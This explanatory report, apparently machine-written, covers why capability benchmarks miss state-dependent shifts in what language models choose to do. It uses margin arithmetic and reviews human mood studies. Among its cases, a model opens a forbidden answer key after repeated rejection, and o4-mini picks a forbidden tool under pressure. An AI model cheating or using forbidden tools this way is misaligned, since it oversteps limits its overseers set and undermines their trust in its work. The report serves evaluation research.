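# Why capability benchmarks can miss state-dependent shifts in what a model chooses to produce

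## What a capability benchmark measures and what it leaves out

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed rule for marking the answers. A language model's score is usually the share of questions it gets right, and developers and regulators rely on these scores to compare models or decide what to deploy. The score covers little of what a model does when a task allows more than one response. That behaviour can change with what came earlier in a conversation without affecting the score.

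In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They rejected its answers seven times in a row, then gave it access to an answer key it was forbidden to open. The model opened the key 38 percentage points more often than it did after seven neutral replies. But the rejections did not make it worse at correcting errors in worked solutions to school arithmetic problems, so a test of arithmetic alone would have shown no difference.

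### From next-token probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From everything in its context (the instructions, the earlier turns, the question and its own reply so far) it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

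Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the person running the model sets. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. At temperature 1, a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. As the temperature approaches 0, the most probable token comes up every time. Any earlier text can therefore alter the reply, and at ordinary temperatures the reply is one of many the model could have given.

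Benchmarks remove most of this variety. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark with 14,079 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The prompt names the subject, shows up to five solved examples, gives the question with four options and ends with "Answer:". In the original procedure, the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the answer, so the model writes no reply. A model that gives the right letter a probability of 0.26 and each of the others slightly less gets the same mark as a model that gives the right letter 0.99.

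GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, lets the model write out its solution. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled one solution per test problem at temperature 0 and checked only the final answer. The solution's tone and length don't affect the score, and the researchers acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

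The GSM8K paper reports results for a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the problems for 100 passes. The share of test problems the model solved with one guess at temperature 0 rose more or less steadily. The share it solved at least once in 100 guesses at temperature 0.7 peaked within the first few passes and then fell, because the model had become overconfident and its attempts covered fewer routes to a solution. The usual GSM8K score records only the model's favoured answer to each problem, so it misses this decline.

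The final step is averaging. If a model answers k of n questions correctly, its score is s = k/n, with a standard error of roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). A score of 90% on the full MMLU test set has a standard error of about a quarter of a point. On 200 questions, a common sample size in studies that alter a model, the standard error is about two points, which gives a 95% interval of about four points either way. Running the same questions under both conditions reduces the uncertainty about the difference, since a hard question tends to be hard in both. Even then, the comparison can only show that the score did not change by more than some amount. The average can also stay the same while individual answers change. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, placed emotional sentences before benchmark questions and warn that a near-zero average change often reflects small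 gains cancelling small losses.

Each question normally starts from a fresh context, preceded only by standard instructions and examples. This makes scores repeatable and comparable between models. As Jhaveri and colleagues point out, it also means that such evaluations in effect test a model in only one condition, before anything has happened to it.

MMLU and GSM8K are both old, and frontier models now routinely exceed 90% on MMLU, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no MMLU score. Other benchmarks have the same problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that on 29 of them, the top models' scores were so close that they barely distinguished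 the models. Researchers now use MMLU and GSM8K mainly to check whether altering a model has damaged it. They run both tests again after the change and treat a steady score as a sign that it broke nothing.

### Capability and disposition

A *capability* is what a model can do when a task requires it and success can be scored, such as working out a percentage discount. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Benchmarks measure performance, and evaluators infer competence from it. A *disposition* is what a model tends to do when several responses are open to it, such as correcting a user's mistaken belief or going along with it. Much of the literature calls this a propensity.

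Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability of success on a question is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b the difficulty of the question, a the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A disposition can fail in either direction, since both the reckless and the overcautious make bad investors, so they give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u and make success proportional to

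σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

where θ now stands for the strength of the tendency. The curve is a hill, high between the two limits and low outside them.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that likes red and must choose between two pots of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can like red much more and still choose correctly. Benchmark questions also differ in how much a model's disposition can vary without changing its mark, and for most questions about chemistry or long division it is hard to think of a disposition that would matter much. Multiple-choice questions can still measure dispositions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did this by writing easy ones whose right answer depended on the tendency under study. Their estimates of disposition and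 capability together predicted performance better than either did alone.

The kind of task matters for the same reason. A *closed-form task* has a fixed correct answer. A GSM8K problem is closed-form even though the model replies in free text, because only one number is right. An *open-ended task* has many acceptable outputs, such as a letter advising a friend on whether to leave a job. Some studies define these categories differently. Akhtar and colleagues report that open-ended benchmarks stop distinguishing between models about as often as closed ones do, but they sort benchmarks by whether the model picks an option or writes freely, so mathematics problems with a single right answer can count as open-ended.

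An *agentic choice* is a decision that a model makes while acting over several steps with tools. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains almost 6,000 tasks built around such choices. In each, the model has two tools that could in principle do the same job, one safe and one that its instructions warn against. The safe tool keeps returning errors, while messages about deadlines or scarce resources add pressure. The model's choice is therefore better evidence of what it would do than of what it can do. The forbidden tool's name affected the choices of OpenAI's o4-mini in a way that no score for skill at using tools would capture. The model chose that tool in 15.8% of cases when the name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when it sounded innocent, although the tool's function and the explicit warnings were identical.

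### States and how researchers produce and read them

A *state* is a temporary condition, set by context or by an intervention, that changes a model's tendencies across several tasks. An example would be a condition in which a model apologises more and takes more forbidden shortcuts after repeated rejection. A single odd answer would not be enough to count as a state. *Induction* is the procedure that puts a person or a model into a state before the measurement, as when Zhao and colleagues put an angry or joyful sentence in front of an exam question. *Valence* is how positive or negative a state is. Repeated replies of "Still wrong. Think harder." should induce a negative state, and repeated thanks should induce a positive one.

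Researchers can also bypass the text and work with a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes on as the model runs. A particular pattern in those numbers, called a "direction", often goes with a particular feature of the text. *Activation steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights, the numbers fixed by training. For instance, Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, took the average difference between a model's activations on positive and negative texts and added it at one layer to shift the sentiment of the output. A *probe* measures how strongly a direction is present without altering anything. Jhaveri and colleagues built a frustration probe this way from labelled conversations and read it just before the point where the model could misbehave.

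This report uses words such as "frustration" and "mood" in a functional sense. A high reading on a frustration probe means that the model's activations resemble those it has in conversations labelled as frustrated, and perhaps that certain behaviour has become more likely. We can't infer from it whether the model experiences anything, a question that Jhaveri and colleagues also set aside.

### Temporary states, drift and training

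A model can behave differently than it did on a benchmark for several reasons, which writers often confuse. One is a *state-dependent shift*, a change in disposition that appears in one state and not in another, with the weights unchanged. Ending the conversation or turning off the steering removes it. The answer-key result is an example, and an experimenter can isolate the shift by comparing two conversations of equal length that differ only in the induction.

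Drift within a long interaction also leaves the weights unchanged and ends with the conversation, but no single event causes it. An assistant might review code strictly at the start of a session and approve nearly everything a hundred turns later. Jhaveri and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's persona drifts over long dialogues and coding sessions. Drift is harder to isolate than an induced state because the length of the context, the subject and the model's own accumulated replies all change together. Isolating it requires measurements at many points in the session and a comparison that holds length constant.

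Training changes a model's weights, so its effects are present from the start of every new conversation. What some writers call drift between successive versions of a model is also an effect of training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to write more warmly. The probability of an error rose by 7.4 percentage points on average across four tests of factual and medical reliability, while scores on MMLU and GSM8K held steady, apart from an 8.6-point fall on MMLU in the smallest model. This lasting change is not state-dependent, but it shows that standard capability benchmarks can miss a change in what a model produces. An evaluator who reran only MMLU and GSM8K would have passed four of the five models. The four reliability tests also had verifiable answers, so in this case the standard benchmarks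 missed the problem because of the questions they contain, not because they use a closed-form format.

### When scores hold and when they move

Capability benchmarks can detect damage caused by steering a model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared ways of steering Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, towards honesty or compassion. One method kept MMLU accuracy within about 3 points of the unsteered model. Another lowered it by about 16 points when steering towards honesty, because it steered strongly even on harmless inputs that needed no correction.

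A steady score can result from how the steering was applied. When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last position in the text, for example, MMLU accuracy stayed flat however strong the steering was. MMLU takes its answer from a single pass through the model, so the steering acted only once, whereas in a long written reply it acts again at every new token. When they steered every position instead, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They switched to GSM8K, where the model has to write, as their main check. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a similar contrast on MMLU, where output under the best rival settings collapsed into fragments of web addresses once the steering covered all tokens.

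So to show that a model's choices shifted while its capability held, a study needs more than an unchanged benchmark score. It also needs evidence that the induction was active while the model answered the closed-form questions, and enough questions to rule out a drop large enough to matter. A *dissociation* is a result that meets this standard, in which one measure shifts and another is shown to stay within a stated bound.

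When a model with fixed weights goes from a neutral condition to an induced one, its score on closed-form tasks changes by Δs, and how often it makes a particular choice on open-ended or agentic tasks changes by Δd. The question is when Δs stays within a small stated bound while Δd is clearly different from zero, and when both measures change.

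## Why a shift can change free choices and leave scores almost unmoved

The same push can have very different effects on a confident answer and on a close choice. Suppose a model has to pick one of two tokens, with logits z₁ and z₂. The softmax formula then gives the first token a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), with m = (z₁ − z₂) / T

Here m is the *margin*, the log-odds of one option over the other. A margin of 0 means even odds, and a margin of 6 means odds of about 400 to 1. Suppose a state moves the margin by 1, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

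If the right answer to a factual question has a margin of 6, a shift against it lowers its probability from 99.75% to 99.33%. A benchmark that grades the model's top answer still gives the same mark. In a free choice with a margin of 0, such as whether to begin feedback on an essay with praise or with criticism, a shift of the same size raises the probability of the option it favors from 50% to 73%.

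| Margin | Probability before | After a shift of 1 against the option | After a shift of 1 towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.33% | 99.91% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| −3.9 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 5.3% |

For small shifts, the change in probability is roughly p(1 − p) times the shift. That factor is 0.25 at an even chance and about 0.0025 at a margin of 6, a hundredfold difference.

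The format of a task matters only insofar as it affects the margin. A model may have a margin of 10 on an open request, such as one for help with a plainly criminal plan, and a margin near 0 on a hard multiple-choice question. But the questions that a good model reliably gets right tend to have large margins, while many open-ended tasks have several reasonable options and so often have small ones.

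When a program always takes the most probable token, a shift changes that choice only if a competing token gains more on the top token than the gap between them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states this condition formally. In an experiment in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a very small Qwen model processed the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32, which changes the logits slightly. Its top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all among the 4.3% with the smallest gaps.

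A benchmark's sensitivity therefore depends on how many of its questions are nearly tied. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) proves that, for small random disturbances, the share of top choices that flip is proportional to the size of the disturbance times the density of margins near zero. If 20 questions in a test of 1,000 have a margin between 0 and 1 in favour of the right answer, a shift of 1 against every right answer lowers the score by two percentage points. The same shift leaves the score unchanged if no questions have margins in that range.

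### Evidence that context and steering move log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether interventions really do add to the log-odds. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, where a yes or a no could match a persona such as a psychopathic one. They placed up to 128 example answers in the context, all in keeping with the persona, and also steered the model towards or away from it. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

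a·s + b + γN^(1−α)

where s is the strength of the steering, N the number of examples, b the model's initial tendency, and a, γ and α constants fitted to the data. Steering therefore adds a fixed amount for each unit of strength, whatever the context. The formula predicted average probabilities that the researchers had held back from the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. It also accounts for a pattern that looks odd in percentages. Steering had a large effect when the examples had brought the model near an even chance, and almost none when many examples had already made the persona's answer nearly certain.

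The formula fits averages over many questions better than single answers, and it breaks down when the steering is very strong. The main experiments covered only choices between two options in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini. The experiments also don't establish that a single state moves unrelated choices by the same amount, which is an assumption used in the table.

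There are good reasons to doubt that it would. A user who angrily insists on a wrong answer pushes against the right one, perhaps by much more than 1, but may have little effect on an unrelated choice. A push can also affect several options at once. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed how strongly it associated a story with anger. If two competing options gain equally, the margin between them doesn't change.

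The size of the push also varies from question to question, so the margin is a good but incomplete guide to which answers will change. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) used the original margin to predict which of a Qwen model's correct multiple-choice answers would fail after the question was reworded. The predictions scored 0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding measurements of how far the rewording had displaced the model's activations raised the score to 0.907.

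### How small changes accumulate

An agent makes many choices in a session, so an act that is rare at any one choice can become likely over the whole session. Suppose an agent has 20 independent opportunities to take a forbidden shortcut and takes each with probability p = 2%. A shift of 1 in the log-odds raises p to about 5.3%. An evaluator who tested a single opportunity would need hundreds of trials to detect the difference. But the chance of at least one shortcut in the session, 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, rises from about 33% to 66%.

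Real opportunities to take a shortcut are rarely independent. If the model in effect decides once at the start of a session and sticks to that decision, the chance that the session contains any shortcut is only 2% in the neutral condition and 5.3% in the induced one, however long the session. The average number of shortcuts per session still rises from 0.4 to about 1.05, but they all occur in a few sessions.

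A model's earlier choices also become part of its context. If they act like the examples in the persona experiments, each refusal makes the next refusal more likely, and the risk over 20 steps is below 66%. After the first shortcut, the same process makes further shortcuts more likely. An evaluator therefore has to run whole sessions to estimate the risk over a session, because calculating it from single-step rates can give a figure that is too high or too low.

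### Forking tokens

A written reply is also a long series of choices, most of them with large margins. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. For each token, they computed the entropy of the model's choice, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one token is certain. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which in a choice between two tokens corresponds to a margin above 6.6. A fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which is roughly the entropy of a 60–40 choice.

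The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", which connect one step of reasoning to the next. The most certain were word endings and fragments of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain ones "forking tokens" because the solution can go in different directions from them. Lowering the temperature at these tokens alone reduced test scores considerably more than lowering it at all the others.

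An earlier study, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), measured how much a single token can change the outcome. It took replies from GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% at each position, and generated 30 continuations from each alternative. In one question about an actress, the right answer was the most likely outcome until the model named the wrong woman in its first step of reasoning. After that, almost every continuation ended with the wrong name.

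Most single tokens had little chance of substantially changing the likely outcome, but those chances added up over a reply. The average chance of completing a reply without sampling such a token was 18% on GSM8K and 13% on MMLU, where the model reasoned in writing before it answered. It was 27% on a story-writing task, although every story had to finish with one of two supplied endings, which left less room for the outcome to vary. Forks are therefore common in closed-form tasks too. A score can still stay steady if most routes lead to the right answer, or if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

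Many forks don't affect the substance of a reply. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help plan a solution, and most of these high-entropy tokens only vary the phrasing. A state might change the wording throughout an essay without changing its advice. Counting changed tokens would then greatly overstate the change in disposition.

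### What benchmark scoring leaves out

A benchmark can also miss a shift because it usually tests a model in a fresh context. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) measured nine biases known from human psychology, such as underestimating how long a project will take. They tested eight models with an isolated prompt, after a neutral message from a user, and after a message that expressed a bias. Even the neutral message increased the measured bias in seven models and reduced it in the eighth, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average strength of bias rose from 0.35 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

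Adding a neutral message raised GPT-4o's bias by 0.019, and replacing that message with a biased one lowered it by 0.020. Because these changes nearly cancelled, comparing only the isolated prompt with the biased conversation would have shown almost no effect.

An average score on closed-form questions can also hide changes in individual answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressing a model, which makes it cheaper to run, could leave its accuracy about the same while many answers changed from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right. The compressed models were also significantly worse at writing free-form replies. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared 1,707 pairs of results from original and compressed models. The typical share of questions that changed between right and wrong was about five times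 the typical change in the score. The two scores were identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. These changes are not state-dependent, because compression changes the model's weights, but an average could hide the effects of a temporary state in the same way.

Some changes in a model's answers don't affect its score. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that rearranging the options in multiple-choice questions sometimes led a model to replace one wrong answer with another on questions it always got wrong, leaving its score on each at zero. This happened especially where the model's two leading options were close.

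Exact-match scoring ignores tone, confidence and effort. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, ran their models at temperature 0 and scored only the final answers, so they could detect an emotion that reversed an answer but not one that only made the model less sure of it.

A scoring rule can also make a model's ability appear to change when it hasn't. Singh used different software to extract the final answers from the same set of a model's GSM8K solutions, and the reported accuracy went from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a state makes a model wordier or less tidy, a strict extraction rule could lower its score, which would look like a loss of mathematical ability when only the presentation has changed.

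### Multiple-choice and free-text measures of values

Changing the format can matter even more when researchers ask about values, because a fixed list may leave out the response a model would otherwise give. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular questionnaire of 62 political propositions, which offers four degrees of agreement or disagreement and no neutral option. When the researchers presented the options without insisting on a choice, all ten models often failed to pick one, and four never picked one. In a sample of the replies that picked no option, 63% gave arguments for both sides.

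The researchers then asked two of the models to write on the same propositions in more realistic settings, such as a blog post, while still requiring a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Free-text answers were also unstable, as small changes to the prompt produced contradictory positions on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral. The comparison shows that the two formats measure different things, but it doesn't settle which comes closer to a model's usual disposition.

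The answer options a model is given can decide whether its stated values seem to match its behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare values in the abstract, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then to choose between actions in concrete dilemmas. When the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" or "depends", the remaining rankings matched the choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed the same two answers, many models chose them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A forced choice makes a near-tie look like a preference, and a small shift has the most effect when the options are nearly tied.

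Questionnaires about a model's own conduct have a similar weakness. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing too readily, and gave each to the models in a fresh conversation. The answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' open-ended replies was only 0.09. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, which human raters judged most reliably, and 0.40 for wordiness, though even that figure is uncertain with 25 models. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also reports only a weak match between the values models endorse on a questionnaire and the values they act on in specific situations.

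These studies compare formats without inducing a state, so the differences they find are no evidence that a model's disposition has changed over time. They do show that an unchanged questionnaire result is poor evidence of unchanged behaviour.

### When scores should move too

The margin account also predicts that benchmark scores should be most sensitive on hard questions with small margins. Wang and Bagci (2026) provide evidence for this in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They damaged eight models by adding noise to the weights, removing layers or compressing them, using seven methods in all, and tested them on 16 short-answer tasks. In every model, tasks with smaller average margins tended to fail earlier, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. The margin predicted the order of failure better than the original accuracy did in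 six of seven models. Naming the capitals of well-known countries survived longest, while sums became more fragile with each extra number to add.

Small shifts have more chances to cause an error in long reasoning. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, each with a 99.5% chance of being right, and any slip ruins the answer. The model then solves 95% of such problems. A shift of 1 against the right move at every step lowers this to 87%, although each step remains more than 98% reliable. A model that notices and corrects its slips would lose less. Simple predictions from margins are also least reliable for long reasoning. Wang and Bagci found that the order in which short tasks failed did not carry over reliably to long-form tasks such as coding and written reasoning.

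Scores should also move when a model can choose to guess or abstain, because the choice to answer is a disposition. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at random on half of the other 40. It gets about 65 right and 15 wrong. If a shift of 1 makes it readier to guess, it attempts about 29 of the 40 and gets roughly 67 right and 22 wrong. Its score rises by about two points, though it knows no more than before. On a test that deducts marks for wrong answers, its score could fall instead.

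Finally, a strong enough intervention damages the model and overcomes even large margins. The drop in score can then overstate the loss of knowledge. When Wang and Bagci asked models to write each answer twice, separated by a comma, 83% of the errors at intermediate levels of damage broke this format, and 79% of those replies still contained the right answer. Scoring content and format separately would distinguish lost knowledge from a failure to follow instructions.

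### Is the gap only a ceiling effect?

A sceptic can use the same formula to challenge any claim that a state changes behaviour but not capability. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 97% is about the same size in log-odds (0.42) as a rise in some choice from 50% to 60% (0.41). The state may therefore have affected both equally, with the benchmark too close to its ceiling to show it.

Even with this objection, an evaluator who looks only at the score still misses a ten-point change in what the model does. But it is a serious objection to the conclusion that the state acts on dispositions in particular. On 200 questions, the difference between 98% and 97% is two extra errors, which could easily be chance, so a near-perfect score on a short test can't rule out a shift as large as the one in behaviour.

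Converting average scores into log-odds is only a rough remedy, because questions differ in their margins. For example, the right answer might have a margin of 6 on 98% of a test's questions and no chance on the rest. If the program samples its answers, a shift of 1 against every right answer changes the log-odds of the average score by only about 0.17, less than a fifth of the true shift.

Large behavioural effects are harder to explain in this way. In the answer-key experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues, repeated rejection raised the rate of cheating by 38 percentage points, which requires a log-odds shift of at least 1.6 whatever the starting rate. If a model had a 98% chance of answering each question correctly, a shift of 1.6 against the correct answers would lower its accuracy to about 91%, which should be detectable with a few hundred questions. But if the correct answers had log-odds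 margins of 6 or more, accuracy would fall by about one point at most, and the objection would still stand.

Comparing choices and factual answers that start from similar margins would settle whether a state's effect is general or selective. If the state moves an even choice by ten points and also moves evenly balanced factual questions by ten points, it is a general disturbance. If the factual questions move less than a small limit fixed in advance, the effect is selective, as the psychologist Joseph Forgas's theory of mood and judgement predicts for people. The factual questions have to be ones where the model's own answer varies from one attempt to the next. A set on which it scores 50% isn't enough, since it may get the same half right and the same half wrong every time.

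## Experiments on mood, judgement and knowledge in people

Since about 1970, psychologists have put people in a good or bad mood and then asked them to judge things unrelated to what caused the mood. Forgas's theory grew out of this work, which bears directly on whether a temporary state changes judgements more than knowledge. An experimenter can change someone's mood in minutes without changing what they have learned, much as a conversation can change a model's state without changing its weights. The comparison applies only to the pattern of results, because people and language models produce answers in different ways.

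### Risk estimates after bad news

In Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky's *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), participants read a short newspaper report of someone's death and then estimated how many people die each year from various causes, such as strokes and floods. Reading the report raised estimates across the list, and the increase did not depend on how similar a cause was to the death reported. Johnson and Tversky had expected similar risks to be affected most, so that a story about a fatal stabbing would raise estimates of homicide more than estimates of natural hazards. A sad story about a character's run of misfortunes, with no mention of risk or death, had almost the same effect, and a happy story lowered the estimates. The mood the stories produced, rather than any information in them, seems to have changed the estimates.

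All these questions have right answers, so they would count as closed-form for a language model. Mood could still change the answers because hardly anyone knows how many people die of strokes in a year, and participants had to estimate from whatever came to mind. An accuracy score might not have shown the change. People tend to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, so a general rise in the estimates makes some more accurate and others less accurate.

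### The weather and life satisfaction

In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) look back on two experiments they had published twenty years earlier on how mood influences judgement. One existing theory held that a sad mood brings sad memories to mind, and that people then judge their lives by those memories. Schwarz and Clore suspected that people instead consult their present feeling and mistake it for a reaction to whatever they are judging. If so, giving people another explanation for the feeling should weaken its influence.

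According to the abstract of *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, 61 students took part in the first experiment. Each sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, described a happy or sad event from their own life in detail, and then rated their satisfaction with life. The researchers told some students that the room had made others feel tense and depressed, told some that it had made others feel elated, and told a control group nothing about its effects. Recalling a sad event lowered students' ratings, but it had little effect on those who could attribute their low mood to the room. Those students had also recalled a sad event, so the memory alone can't explain the lower ratings.

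In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, pretending to call from out of town. The interviewer asked one group only about their lives. The interviewer first asked a second group, as an aside, how the weather was, and told a third group that the study was about weather and mood. People were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, but only when the interviewer had not mentioned the weather. Mentioning it changed people's answers only on rainy days, just as the story about the room had changed answers only among students in a sad mood.

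The study behind this famous result was small, with six conditions of about 14 people each. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.69 points, according to Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioural research. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 0.64 points, so it would have to reach about 1.3 points to be statistically significant by the usual test. Any effect that a study of this size detects will therefore look large, whatever its true size. The sunny-day calls were also all made on the first two sunny days of spring, and something else about those days could have raised the ratings. The question about the weather partly guards against this, since it should not cancel the effect of, say, an approaching holiday.

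Larger studies have found much weaker effects. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared life satisfaction with the day's weather for more than a million Americans. Most weather conditions were unrelated to life satisfaction, and the few effects they detected were very small. In 2017, Yap and colleagues reported nine experiments on whether mood changes how people rate their lives. The effects were generally weak and far smaller than those reported in 1983.

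Defenders of the original result can point out that ordinary surveys rarely reach people on the first fine day after months of grey skies. They have also objected that respondents in a large survey analysis by Feddersen and colleagues had answered other questions first, so their mood might have affected those answers instead. Data Colada replies that people in the 1983 study were already hours into a rainy day when they were phoned, and had presumably judged other things by then. The newer data were no noisier either, with a standard deviation of 1.52. The experiments by Yap and colleagues are harder to dismiss because they included direct attempts to change people's mood. Mood may still influence life satisfaction a little, but the weather study is poor evidence of a large influence.

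### Fear and anger

Johnson and Tversky had compared good moods with bad ones. Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, argued that two equally unpleasant emotions can have opposite effects. Fear involves a sense that events are uncertain and beyond anyone's control, whereas anger involves a sense that events are certain and someone is responsible. On their account, people carry these assumptions over to unrelated matters, so fearful people should see more risk and angry people less.

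Lerner and Keltner tested this on 97 students, using questionnaires about how prone they were to fear and anger. The students then estimated annual deaths from 12 causes, knowing that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year. Students more prone to fear gave higher estimates. With fear held constant, those more prone to anger gave lower ones. The partial correlations were modest, at about 0.24 for fear and −0.20 for anger, and the result for anger only just reached statistical significance. The study measured lasting differences between people and didn't induce emotions, so on its own it can't show that a temporary state has these effects.

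In the last of the four studies in the follow-up, *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner induced the emotions. Fearful people again made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* extended the finding to a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of September 11. Fear raised their estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, and anger lowered both, whether the researchers had induced the emotion or participants already felt it.

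One of the 2001 studies is especially relevant to when a state matters. Lerner and Keltner sorted possible life events by how certain and controllable they seemed, and asked people how likely each event was to happen to them. Angry and fearful people's estimates differed much more for the ambiguous events than for the clear ones.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three studies, but not the one that induced emotions, with 780 Americans online. The original results needed checking because two of the studies had only 75 and 118 participants, and some results were significant only by a lenient one-sided test, or not even by that. The replication supported the theory for optimism about the future in general and for ambiguous events, but not for negative events or risk preference. The researchers measured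 risk preference by asking people to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble with lives during a pandemic.

Even the supportive results depend on a statistical adjustment. In a draft by Lu and colleagues, anger and fear tended to occur in the same people (a correlation of 0.54), and proneness to anger alone went with slightly *less* optimism (−0.15). Anger can therefore predict optimism only in an analysis that holds the other emotions constant. Lu and colleagues also measured hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, involves uncertainty. Hopeful people were more optimistic than others (0.43), although the theory implies that they should be pessimistic about ambiguous events. The simpler division into pleasant and unpleasant feelings predicts that result better. In *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, Chambers (2024) gives an editor's verdict that the replication's evidence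 is mixed.

The direction of an effect can depend on the question as well as the emotion. Schwarz and Clore discuss experiments by Leonard Martin and colleagues in which people judged how well a sad story had succeeded in making them sad. People in a happy mood tended to say it had failed. Schwarz and Clore think these people still took their good mood as a sign that the story was pleasant, which counted against it as a sad story. A researcher who expected good moods to raise every rating would have misread the result.

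An emotion does not always spread to other judgements. Lerner and Keltner cite an experiment in which anger at a crime made people more punitive in unrelated cases only if the criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality. In another experiment, anger had less effect on people who expected to justify their decisions to someone else. Showing that an experiment made people angry is therefore not enough to show that the anger affected their later judgements.

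### Mood in a gambling game

The Iowa Gambling Task is a card game that lets researchers follow a player's choices as the player learns. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a player who starts with a $2,000 loan and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins money, and some also carry a penalty. The player knows nothing about the decks at first but sees the gain and loss after each draw. The original version had these payoffs:

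| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Several, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Several, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

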